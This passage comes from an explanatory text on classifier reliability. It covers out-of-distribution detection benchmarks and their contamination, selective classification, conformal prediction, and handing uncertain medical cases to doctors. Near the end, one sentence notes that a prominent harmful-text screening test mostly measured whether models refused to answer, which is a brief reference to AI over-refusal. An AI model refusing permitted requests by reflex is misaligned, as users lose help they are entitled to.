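These tests used clean pictures of familiar categories. Adaloglou and colleagues also ran them with blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged pictures of the same categories, keeping the unfamiliar sets unchanged. Mean AUROC over six sets fell from 0.925 to 0.762 for MCM and from 0.946 to 0.889 for ClusterMine. A detector that can tell a new object apart from a clean photograph of a dog may therefore be much worse at telling it apart from a blurred one.

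### Unfamiliar test sets with familiar contents

A test of how well a classifier detects unfamiliar classes is valid only if the unfamiliar pictures contain none of the classes it was trained on. In 2023 Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked the test sets commonly used with ImageNet and found that in some of them, more than half of the pictures showed objects from ImageNet's categories. They estimated that almost 60% of the Places set overlaps with ImageNet, according to Adaloglou and colleagues. As a replacement, they released NINCO, a set cleaned by hand.

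Such overlap can lower a good detector's AUROC. If 60% of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures scored exactly like familiar ones, a detector that ranked all the others perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Yet the six detectors above reached 0.90 to 0.92 on Places. Many of the overlapping pictures must therefore have scored as less familiar than ordinary ImageNet photographs, perhaps because the known object is a small part of the scene. Rejecting these pictures raises a detector's AUROC even though they contain a known class.

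Contamination can also change which method appears best. MCM had the highest AUROC of the six methods on Places, where the differences were small, and the lowest on NINCOv2, whose pictures were selected by hand to avoid overlap.

### A known class labelled as unknown

The opposite mistake is to leave the "unknown" class in the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes an example of this with a classifier for scanned business documents. The detector switched off parts of the classifier at random and measured how much the classifier's features changed. It was supposed to flag memos as unknown, but its AUROC was 0.326, well below the chance level of 0.5. Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour detection also did badly, at 0.555 and 0.634.

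The classifier had been trained on memos, and the detector's sample of familiar documents included them. The detector correctly treated memos as familiar, but the test counted this as an error. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the same detector reached 0.911. The two standard methods rose to 0.937 and 0.924, so the new detector was no better than the old ones.

The mistake produced a recognisable pattern. A linear classifier given labelled examples of both groups could separate memos from the other documents perfectly, because the network had learned to recognise memos. The ordinary detectors, which saw only the familiar sample, could not. When a class is truly new and difficult, even the linear classifier tends to be imperfect. In a test on newsgroup messages, it reached an AUROC of 0.882 for messages about Mac hardware, while the detectors scored between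 0.51 and 0.60.

Balachandran based a check on this pattern that needs no retraining. It raises an alarm if the labelled comparison is nearly perfect but no ordinary detector reaches 0.65. The check identified 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated tests and raised one false alarm in 32 clean ones. Many of these tests shared networks and data, so the 52 results are not independent.

The check flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar collections, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. Balachandran attributes this to the pair's difficulty rather than to a leak. The memo split came from Balachandran's own earlier audit, and the published method examined in that audit had correctly kept its unknown class out of training. The case therefore shows how badly such a mistake can distort a result, but it is not evidence that the mistake is common in published benchmarks.

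### The case against detectors built on classifiers

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers measure the wrong quantity, and that cleaner tests and better scores cannot fix this main problem. Feature scores measure distance from the training examples, and logit scores measure uncertainty about which known label to choose. Neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution, and a detector fails wherever its score and that probability differ. In one such failure, a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks confused dogs with cats.

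Researchers used an oracle test to find out how far this problem extends to larger networks. They computed features for familiar and unfamiliar pictures using networks trained on ImageNet. They then trained a linear classifier, the oracle, to separate the two groups by these features and tested it on further pictures. The oracle has a large advantage over a real detector, which has no labelled examples of what it must detect. If even the oracle confuses some of the pictures, their features probably overlap.

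The oracle confused some of them, especially in ImageNet-OOD, whose pictures come from a larger version of ImageNet and belong to categories that do not overlap in meaning with the familiar 1,000. Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC an irreducible error. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary, and a detector based on nearest neighbours might separate some pictures that the oracle cannot.

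Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar pictures to reduce the features to a few main directions, then computed the Mahalanobis distance. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist. A developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will look like therefore can't choose the right features in advance. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which are designed to do this from familiar data alone, improved detection little or not at all for vision transformers.

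Logit scores also fail when a classifier is uncertain about familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, so the classifier is uncertain which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. The scores can also fail because a network is confident about something it has never seen. On pictures of striped textures, they did about as well as chance.

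FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar pictures accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Averaged over 14 networks and three unfamiliar sets, it was 66.5% for maximum softmax probability and above 60% for the other logit scores. These averages include old, small networks. On ImageNet-OOD, with the largest logit as the score, the percentage accepted was 85% for the smallest network and 45% for the largest network.

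Li and colleagues ran a less convincing test on text, using a language model trained to judge whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs based on image captions, the FPR95 was at least 95%, no better than random scores. But these pairs use the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift, and the model may have labelled them correctly. A second set, made from questions and possible answers, is better evidence because its task is different. The FPR95 on that set was still above 80%.

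### Why the usual remedies fall short

Combining the two types of score did not reliably help. Adding maximum softmax probability to Mahalanobis distance improved detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.

Li and colleagues also reject epistemic uncertainty as a general solution, because it shrinks as data from familiar classes accumulate, even though the model learns no more about the unknown classes. They trained a last layer with a Laplace approximation to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, it got worse at detecting other classes, and its performance approached that of an ordinary last layer.

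This argument is strongest for a model whose parameters can all be determined by enough familiar data, such as a single layer on fixed features. It is weaker for separately trained deep networks, which can agree on every familiar input and still disagree elsewhere, just as several rules could fit the same labelled lesions in the earlier example. More familiar data would not necessarily remove that disagreement, but the networks are not guaranteed to disagree about a particular unknown class.

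Outlier exposure improved detection for most sets of unknown classes but made the classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with extra pictures from ImageNet as outliers. Its accuracy on familiar categories under covariate shift was more than 10% lower than a normally trained network's, and it was also less accurate on ordinary test pictures. Two of the three shifted test sets also contain ImageNet pictures, so the network may have learned to treat that style of picture as a sign of an outlier. The drop in accuracy may be different with other outliers.

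A model that fits the familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The Mahalanobis distance relies on normal distributions fitted to the familiar data. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance with one that treats all directions alike. The model then fitted familiar pictures worse but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. A large image generator trained on ImageNet was reasonably good at detecting iNaturalist pictures but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

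The error falls slowly as networks get larger. Li and colleagues examined 12 networks. With the largest, a vision transformer trained on pictures from the internet, the oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every size, largely because it could not identify which features were relevant.

### How much of the argument stands

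Li and colleagues agree that training on many categories generally improves detection, and write that pretraining on diverse data "softens the misspecification" when the data include examples similar to the unfamiliar inputs. Among 54 networks, detection improved almost in step with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%, after which the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best networks had been pretrained on the collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, so their results overstate how much pretraining helps detect new classes.

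In later results on ImageNet-OOD, ClusterMine reached an AUROC of 0.915 and an FPR95 of 38%, whereas maximum softmax probability on ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, had an FPR95 of 77%. ClusterMine uses CLIP, which learned from captions about far more than the 1,000 familiar categories. Its result shows that such data can supply information missing from training on the familiar categories alone.

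Balachandran comments directly on Li and colleagues' paper and regards the two papers as complementary, because a mislabelled class can be removed from a test, while the limit Li and colleagues describe remains in a clean test. Balachandran found a similar limit in 19 clean tests. Switching off parts of the network caused changes that contained enough information for a labelled comparison to reach an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, but no detector fitted only to familiar data did as well.

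A detector built on a classifier can fail without warning, but it can still be useful. Its score can be a poor substitute for the right probability and still rank most pairs correctly, as the near-OOD results of Genç and colleagues show. How useful the detector is depends on whether the unknown inputs in a particular setting produce unusual features or logits, and testing on a benchmark of other inputs cannot establish this.

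### When detection can be learned at all

Fang and colleagues studied the question mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error its type of classifier can achieve when given enough of them. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

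Reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs has been proved impossible in general if they can overlap with familiar ones. As an invented example, suppose that at each of two clinics, half of all lesions belong to unknown diseases and 20% of the familiar lesions are grey. At the first clinic, 60% of the unknown lesions are grey, and at the second, only 5% are. The remaining unknown lesions have a colour that no familiar lesion has, so they are easy to reject. But a grey lesion is probably unknown at the first clinic and probably familiar at the second.

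| Rule for grey lesions | Errors at the first clinic | Errors at the second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 30% of all lesions | 2.5% |
| Reject | 10% | 10% |

Rejecting grey lesions works better at the first clinic, and accepting them works better at the second. But the familiar examples are the same at both clinics, so the better rule for each can't be learned from them, however many there are.

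Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. If there are infinitely many possible inputs and the classifier's flexibility is limited in a technical sense, it cannot fit the boundary of the familiar inputs closely enough to exclude unfamiliar ones wherever they might lie.

Detection is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, and the classifier can represent any rule. With enough examples, the algorithm will have seen practically every familiar input and can reject everything else. The number of possible digital pictures of a given size is finite, but for colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels it has about 7,400 digits, so no training set could come close to covering the familiar ones. Fang and colleagues also show that detection can become learnable when only certain distributions can occur.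 A developer has to justify such a restriction from knowledge of the setting.

These theorems concern guarantees over whole families of distributions, so a detector could still work well on one hospital's unfamiliar inputs. But they imply that its success must depend on something beyond the familiar examples, such as features from broader training or a correct assumption about which unfamiliar inputs will appear.

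### False alarms when unknown inputs are rare

Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to unknown classes, and the detector's threshold accepts 95% of the known inputs. Suppose also that its FPR95, the share of unknown inputs accepted at that threshold, is 60%, slightly better than the average for logit scores in the tests by Li and colleagues. The detector would then flag 40 unknown inputs and 495 known ones.

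| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Unknown | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 535 flags (7.5%) are right, so a person who checks every flag looks at about 13 inputs for each unknown one. The share of unknown inputs among those the system accepts falls only from 1% to 0.63%.

Even a better detector would be wrong in most of its flags at this threshold. With an FPR95 of 30%, which ClusterMine achieved on NINCO, 70 of 565 flags would be correct, or 12%. A detector that caught all 100 unknown inputs would still be correct in only 17% of its flags, because 495 known inputs would also be flagged at this threshold. For half of its flags to be correct, a detector that catches 40 unknown inputs could flag at most 40 known ones, so it would have to accept 99.6% of the known inputs.

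The share of flags that are right also depends on how common unknown inputs are. If there were 1,000 of them instead of 100, the original detector would flag 400 unknown and 450 known inputs, and 47% of its flags would be right. Its AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same. A hospital therefore needs to estimate how often unknown diseases occur among its patients before it can use a published figure to predict how many alarms its staff would have to check.

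## Declining to answer and giving several answers

A classifier that must always give one label will do so even when two are almost equally likely. A system built around it can instead withhold the answers most likely to be wrong, which is called selective classification. Or it can give a prediction set, which lists every label that remains plausible. Both approaches reduce the number of wrong answers that go unnoticed, but someone else must decide the unresolved cases.

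### When declining costs less than answering

A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier and a score, often the classifier's confidence. It answers if the score reaches a threshold and declines otherwise. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers.

The threshold can follow from costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs $c$. If the most probable label is right with probability $p$, answering costs $1 - p$ on average. Declining is cheaper when $c < 1 - p$, or

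$$p < 1 - c$$

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied the problem for character recognition in 1957. With three labels, the highest probability is always at least one third, so declining never lowers the expected penalty if the penalty for declining is at least two thirds of the penalty for an error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the penalty for declining varies from input to input.

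If $c$ is 0.2, the system should answer when its confidence is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability does not matter, only whether it is above the threshold. The decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, so a developer can train a system to recognise which side of the threshold an input is on without estimating the probability.

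However, the rule gives the best decisions only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. If answers given with 85% confidence are right only 70% of the time, the system above will still give them, at an average cost of 0.3 each, even though declining would cost 0.2.

Errors often differ in how much harm they do, and *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's rule to such cases. Suppose a needless biopsy does 1 unit of harm and a missed melanoma does 100. If a lesion is a melanoma with probability $p$, the expected harm is $1 - p$ with a biopsy and $100p$ without one. A biopsy is therefore better when $1 - p < 100p$, or when $p$ is above 1/101 (about 1%). If a classifier gives a lesion probabilities of 97% for mole, 2%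 for melanoma and 1% for keratosis, the lesion should get a biopsy even though it is probably a mole.

Now add the option of sending the patient to a specialist, at a total cost of 0.2.

| Action | Average cost | Cheapest when the probability of melanoma is |
|---|---|---|
| No biopsy | $100p$ | below 0.2% |
| Specialist | 0.2 | between 0.2% and 80% |
| Biopsy | $1 - p$ | above 80% |

These decisions depend on very small probabilities, which are hard to check. Even if the classifier's 1% probability of melanoma is accurate, a clinic that collects 100 lesions given that probability has a 37% chance of finding no melanomas among them. The usual ECE doesn't test these small probabilities, because it uses only the probability of the chosen label.

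### The accuracy-coverage curve

When nobody can quantify the harm of wrong answers and of declining to answer, a developer can choose how many inputs to decline and measure the accuracy of the remaining answers. The accuracy-coverage curve plots this accuracy for every possible threshold for declining.

A perfect score would decline all the wrong answers before any right one. If the classifier's accuracy on all inputs is $a$, the highest possible accuracy at coverage $c$ (now the share answered, not the cost) is

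$$\text{bound}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

The skin classifier from the earlier example gets 9,500 of 10,000 lesions right. Suppose its confidence gives the following results.

| Coverage | Answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Upper bound | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 500 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0 |
| 98% | 9,800 | 400 | 95.9% | 96.9% | 1.0 |
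| 90% | 9,000 | 200 | 97.8% | 100% | 2.2 |
| 70% | 7,000 | 70 | 99.0% | 100% | 1.0 |

Declining 1,000 lesions removes 300 of the 500 errors. It also withholds 700 answers that were right.

Researchers disagree about how to summarise such a curve in one number. The area under it favours classifiers that are already accurate when they decline nothing, so Rabanser and Papernot use the average gap to the upper bound instead. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) proposes a measure that can be read as the average risk of an undetected failure. It counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs, including declined ones. In the table, these shares are 5%, 4%, 2% and 0.7%. Using this measure substantially changed the rankings of 13 confidence scores on five of six data sets, so which score is "best" may depend on the summary chosen.

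### Why classifiers fall short of the bound

Rabanser and Papernot ask what causes the gap. They derive an upper limit on it with five terms:

$$\text{gap}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

| Term | Source of the gap | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | The input does not settle the label, or the labels are noisy | Repeated labels, training that tolerates noisy labels |
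| Approximation | The network is too simple to learn the best rule | A larger network, pretraining |
| Ranking | Some wrong answers get higher confidence than right ones | Ensembles, a separate network that predicts errors |
| Statistical | There are too few held-out examples | More held-out examples |
| Miscellaneous | Training stopped short of the best weights, or the inputs have changed | Better training, data from the new setting |

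The statistical term is the easiest to quantify. If a developer uses 1,000 held-out examples to choose a threshold for 90% coverage, the actual coverage will typically differ from 90% by about 1 percentage point.

Ranking error is different from poor calibration. Suppose half of a set of photographs are clear and half are blurred, and a classifier is right about 95% of the clear ones and 75% of the blurred ones. If it assigns 85% confidence to every photograph, it is perfectly calibrated. But if it has to decline half of them, it can only choose at random, so its accuracy on the rest stays at 85%, when declining the blurred ones would have raised it to 95%.

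The five terms are a useful checklist, but they do not show how much each cause contributes to a measured gap. The gap cannot be larger than the error rate among the answered inputs. If approximation error means the accuracy lost by not choosing the most probable label, Bayes noise and approximation error already add up to that error rate, so the limit would hold without the ranking term. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the causes interact, for example because a larger network often improves both approximation and ranking.

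They show that calibration does not move the curve if it keeps the confidences in the same order. The 10% of inputs with the lowest confidence, for example, are the same before and after the correction, so the system declines the same inputs.

Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence when there are three or more labels. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot's paper, one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their confidences are 58% and 51% at a temperature of 1, but 41% and 43% at a temperature of 3, so the second input ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be extremely rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That reason isn't sufficient, because two inputs change places whenever the temperature at which their confidences cross lies anywhere between 1 and the chosen temperature. The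 experiments are better evidence that the effect is small.

In those experiments, Rabanser and Papernot trained networks of three sizes on CIFAR-100 and compared several sources of confidence. These included self-adaptive training, which changes the labels of uncertain examples during training, and ensembles with five members.

| Network | Confidence from | ECE | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Softmax | 0.142 | 0.086 |
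| Small convolutional network | Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Small convolutional network | Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 |
| Small convolutional network | Ensemble | 0.019 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | Softmax | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18 | Ensemble | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Softmax | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| WideResNet-50 | Ensemble | 0.030 | 0.026 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the expected calibration error (ECE) but barely reduced the gap. The thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports the same pattern for photographs of 196 types of car, where the small network's ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.025 while the gap went from 0.176 to 0.177. Using an ensemble reduced the gap for every network. Replacing the small network with a single ResNet-18 reduced it even more, but replacing ResNet-18 with a single WideResNet-50 helped less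 than using an ensemble of ResNet-18s.

Calibration still matters for declining under Chow's rule, which sets the probability below which a classifier should decline. An overconfident classifier will then answer too often, and temperature scaling can correct that. Calibration does not matter if the developer instead fixes the share of inputs to decline.

Corrections that treat labels differently can change the order in which the system declines inputs, for better or worse. Rabanser and Papernot advise against vector scaling and binning, citing a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which these methods consistently made confidence worse at separating right from wrong answers. Binning also gives many inputs the same confidence, so the system has to choose among them at random. But in the earlier example of mole and keratosis calls at 90% confidence, correcting them to 82% and 98% would let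 the system decline the mole calls first. The remaining keratosis calls would be 98% accurate, compared with 90% if the system declined half the calls at random. Whether such a correction helps depends on how much the labels differ and whether there are enough held-out examples to measure the difference.

A developer can test for ranking error by training a small extra network to predict, from the features, which answers are wrong. If it predicts errors better than the classifier's confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence leaves out. On CIFAR-10, the extra network predicted errors only slightly better than confidence did. On CIFAR-100 and the car dataset, it did considerably better than softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly better than the ensemble.

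Rabanser and Papernot also tested the language model Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions in many subjects. The average gap was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. For the smaller version, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the "noisiest" quarter. They attribute the difference to Bayes noise, but they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the noisy quarter may include questions with a clear answer that the model did not know.

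### Declining at a new hospital

Selective classification offers less protection when the inputs change. Rabanser and Papernot used Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue for detecting cancer, where the test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. On the new images, the accuracy-coverage curve fell further below its upper bound. The same happened with artificially damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, and the gap grew as the damage became more severe. They conclude that under such shifts, declining the least confident answers no longer isolates the easy inputs.

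Part of the wider gap may reflect lower accuracy. A classifier that declines at random has a gap of at most 5 percentage points if its accuracy is 95%, but up to 20 points if its accuracy is 80%. The gap can therefore grow even if confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as before. Whatever the cause, a threshold that left an acceptable number of errors in the old images may leave too many in the new ones, and the hospital needs labelled images of its own to find out.

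### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

A monitor is a program that checks a classifier's answers during use and stops those that seem unsafe. It can use the same scores as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a monitor by how many wrong answers it stops, whether or not the inputs were unfamiliar.

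Rejecting unfamiliar inputs differs from rejecting wrong answers in two situations. When the classifier mistakes a familiar type of melanoma for a mole, a detector of unfamiliar inputs should accept the picture, so it doesn't catch the error. When the classifier correctly labels a familiar object in unusually bright light, the detector may reject a correct answer. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 pictures in steps, and one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No step clearly marks where the pictures become out-of-distribution, though each answer can still be judged right or wrong.

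To measure the difference, they simulated a perfect detector that rejects every unfamiliar input and accepts every familiar one. They tested it with two networks and 27 unfamiliar sets, which included new classes, altered pictures and adversarial attacks (small changes designed to cause errors). Even for new classes, where every answer to an unfamiliar input is wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most tests. It missed a larger share of errors for the altered pictures and the attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

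The 7% figure depends on how many unfamiliar inputs the test contains, and the problem is worse when they are rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to unknown classes, and a classifier labels 95% of the other 9,900 correctly, it makes 495 errors on known inputs and 100 on unknown ones. A perfect detector of unknown classes would prevent 100 of these 595 errors, or 17%.

The choice of standard also changed which monitors looked best. Of the six that Guérin and colleagues compared, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unfamiliar inputs. They also found that leaving out the training examples that a network misclassifies gives this monitor a better representation of normal inputs. This raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with a very slight increase in false alarms.

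*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard because it avoids having to define "OOD". Under this standard, the monitor should stop the classifier's answer if that answer is wrong, which also settles the earlier dispute about whether a detector should flag a familiar object seen through a new scanner.

A test based on errors still needs a realistic mix of inputs. A monitor that catches most confusions between moles and melanomas may miss every disease unknown to the classifier, and a test without such diseases will not reveal this. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend that tests include unfamiliar inputs. Detecting a change in the inputs is also useful when most answers are still right. If a new scanner reduces accuracy from 94% to 80%, the hospital should know that the error rate has more than tripled.

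### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into prediction sets that contain the true label with a chosen frequency. The method goes back to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998. Its most common version leaves the classifier unchanged and requires only labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on.

Suppose a clinic has 99 such examples and wants at most 10% of the sets to miss the true label. For each example, it computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, so that a high score means the classifier did badly. It then sorts the scores and takes the one in position

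$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\alpha$ is the error target and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the prediction set for a new lesion contains every label with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 30%.

| Lesion | Mole | Melanoma | Keratosis | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
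| Hard to distinguish | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Mole, melanoma |
| Unknown disease | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Mole |

The set for the first lesion correctly includes both plausible diagnoses. The set for the second contains a single, wrong label because the method can only choose among the known labels and the classifier is confident in one of them.

The guarantee is

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(X)$ is the prediction set for input $X$ and $Y$ is its true label. The proof needs only that the 99 examples and the new lesion are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The new lesion's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among all the scores (assuming no ties). Its true label is in the set exactly when that position is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%.

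This argument applies to any classifier, even one whose probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor classifier has high scores on the held-out examples, which raises the threshold and produces larger sets. If it always gave each of the three labels a probability of one third, every set would contain all three, and the guarantee would hold but be useless.

With fewer than nine held-out examples and a 10% target, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so every set must contain every label. The 90% is an average over possible held-out samples as well as new lesions, so the true share of sets that contain the right label varies with the held-out sample. It typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points for a sample of 99 and by about 1 point for a sample of 999.

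### An average over categories and patients

The guarantee can hold on average but not for the most important category. Suppose 10% of lesions are melanomas, 40% are moles and 50% are keratoses, and the sets contain the true label for 60% of melanomas, 90% of moles and 96% of keratoses. The average is 6% + 36% + 48% = 90%, which meets the guarantee, but 40% of patients with melanoma get a set that leaves it out.

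The 90% guarantee also does not hold separately for sets of each size. If 60% of the sets have one label and contain the correct label 85% of the time, and the rest have two labels and contain it 97.5% of the time, the average is still 90%. A system that answers only when the set has a single label would then be wrong in 15% of its answers.

Class-conditional conformal prediction computes a separate threshold for each label from held-out examples of that label alone. If the 90th highest melanoma probability among 99 held-out melanomas is 5%, the method includes "melanoma" in the set for every lesion to which the classifier gives a melanoma probability of at least 5%. At least 90% of melanomas then get a set that includes melanoma, on average over held-out samples. The sets become larger, since a lesion with probabilities of 90% for mole and 6% for melanoma now gets both labels.

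This version also needs many more examples. If one lesion in ten is a melanoma, the clinic has to collect about 990 lesions to get 99 melanomas. A disease with only five held-out cases goes into every set, whatever its probability. In return, the guarantee still holds under label shift. If 90% of the patients in each category get a set containing the true label, so do 90% of all patients, however common each category becomes, as long as the cases within it still look the same.

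Covariate shift breaks the exchangeability that the ordinary coverage guarantee relies on. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true label for 94% of sharp photographs and 74% of blurred ones. If 20% of photographs are blurred, average coverage is 90%. At a clinic where 60% are blurred, it falls to 82%.

A weighted version of the method gives each held-out example the weight $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, as when refitting the temperature under covariate shift. The threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

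$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $s_i$ is the score of held-out example $i$. At the new clinic, blurred photographs are three times as common as before and get a weight of 3, while sharp ones get 0.5. Suppose the 99 examples include 20 blurred photographs, which also have the highest scores. For a new blurred photograph, the threshold is then the third highest score instead of the tenth highest, so the set will usually be larger.

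If a new input has more than 10% of the total weight, no threshold satisfies the formula, so the set must contain every label. This is reasonable for an input unlike almost all the held-out examples. The exact guarantee requires the true weights, which a clinic can only estimate, and assumes that the correct label for each input has not changed.

### Handing cases to people

Declining a case improves the final result only if whoever takes it over does better than the classifier would have. In the accuracy-coverage example, the classifier declined 1,000 lesions and would have diagnosed 700 of them correctly. Doctors who diagnose 80% of these lesions correctly raise the total number of right answers from 9,500 to 9,600. Doctors who diagnose only 70% correctly leave the total at 9,500 and have more work to do. Doctors' usual accuracy is a poor guide to how well they will do on the declined lesions,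 because these are likely to be hard for people too.

Chow's rule can take this into account by letting the cost of declining depend on the case. If a doctor would be right about a lesion with probability $h$ and the doctor's time costs $t$, declining costs $1 - h + t$, and the system should decline when

$$p < h - t$$

With a penalty of 0.05 for the doctor's time, the system should hand over a lesion it has classified with 60% confidence if doctors are right about 90% of similar lesions, but not if they are right about 62%. Estimating $h$, the doctors' accuracy, requires records of their diagnoses for such cases, together with the correct answers.

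Handing over control can also fail if the system does it at the wrong time. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments with a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the program hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level and compared several rules for when to do so.

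The two best rules were to ask for help when the program's highest action probability was low and to ask at random at each step, which made levels that took longer more likely to be handed over. Ensembles and a method that detects unusual inputs did no better than choosing levels at random. Plaut describes all the rules as moderately successful at best, and notes that asking at random at each step worked only because heading for the wall did no harm. The experiment involved one game rather than a classifier, but it suggests that a detector that does well on image benchmarks may choose the wrong cases to hand over. Plaut adds that people may respond too slowly, so a system also needs something safe to do while it waits.

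People who take over a case may rely too much on the classifier's suggestion, a tendency called automation bias. The doctors above are right about 80% of the declined lesions on their own, while the classifier is right about only 70%. Suppose the doctors adopt the classifier's label in half of these cases, regardless of whether it is right. Their accuracy then falls to 75%, which removes half the benefit of declining. A clinic can measure this effect by having doctors diagnose comparable cases with and without the suggestion. It can also show the suggestion only after a doctor has recorded a diagnosis, though the doctor may still change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

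Prediction sets may reduce this pressure when they list both mole and melanoma, but they could increase it for an unknown disease. A doctor who hears that the sets are "90% reliable" has no reason to suspect that a set with the single label "mole" was produced for a disease missing from the classifier's training data. The answers the system does give also need some checking. In the example, 200 of the 9,000 are wrong, and a doctor who assumes the system has declined all the difficult cases is less likely to notice the errors.

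Rabanser and Papernot warn that a selective classifier may decline more often for some groups of people, who then wait longer or get no decision. An institution could also use stated uncertainty as an excuse not to serve people it would rather avoid. They recommend publishing results separately for each group and documenting what happens to the people whose cases the classifier declines.

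## Results in medicine, military imagery and the screening of harmful text

The skin classifier in the running example was given only the three kinds of lesion it was trained to recognize. Classifiers used in hospitals, armies and content filters also receive inputs that nobody planned for, and their errors can injure people. Published tests in these fields often cover only part of the problem, and one prominent test mostly measured whether models refused to answer.

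### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Network for Melanoma Recognition*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how such marks affect a commercial classifier that separates melanomas from moles. They compared pictures of 130 lesions without ink, with ink, and cropped to reduce the background.

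| Pictures | Melanomas found (of 23) | Moles called melanoma (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 |

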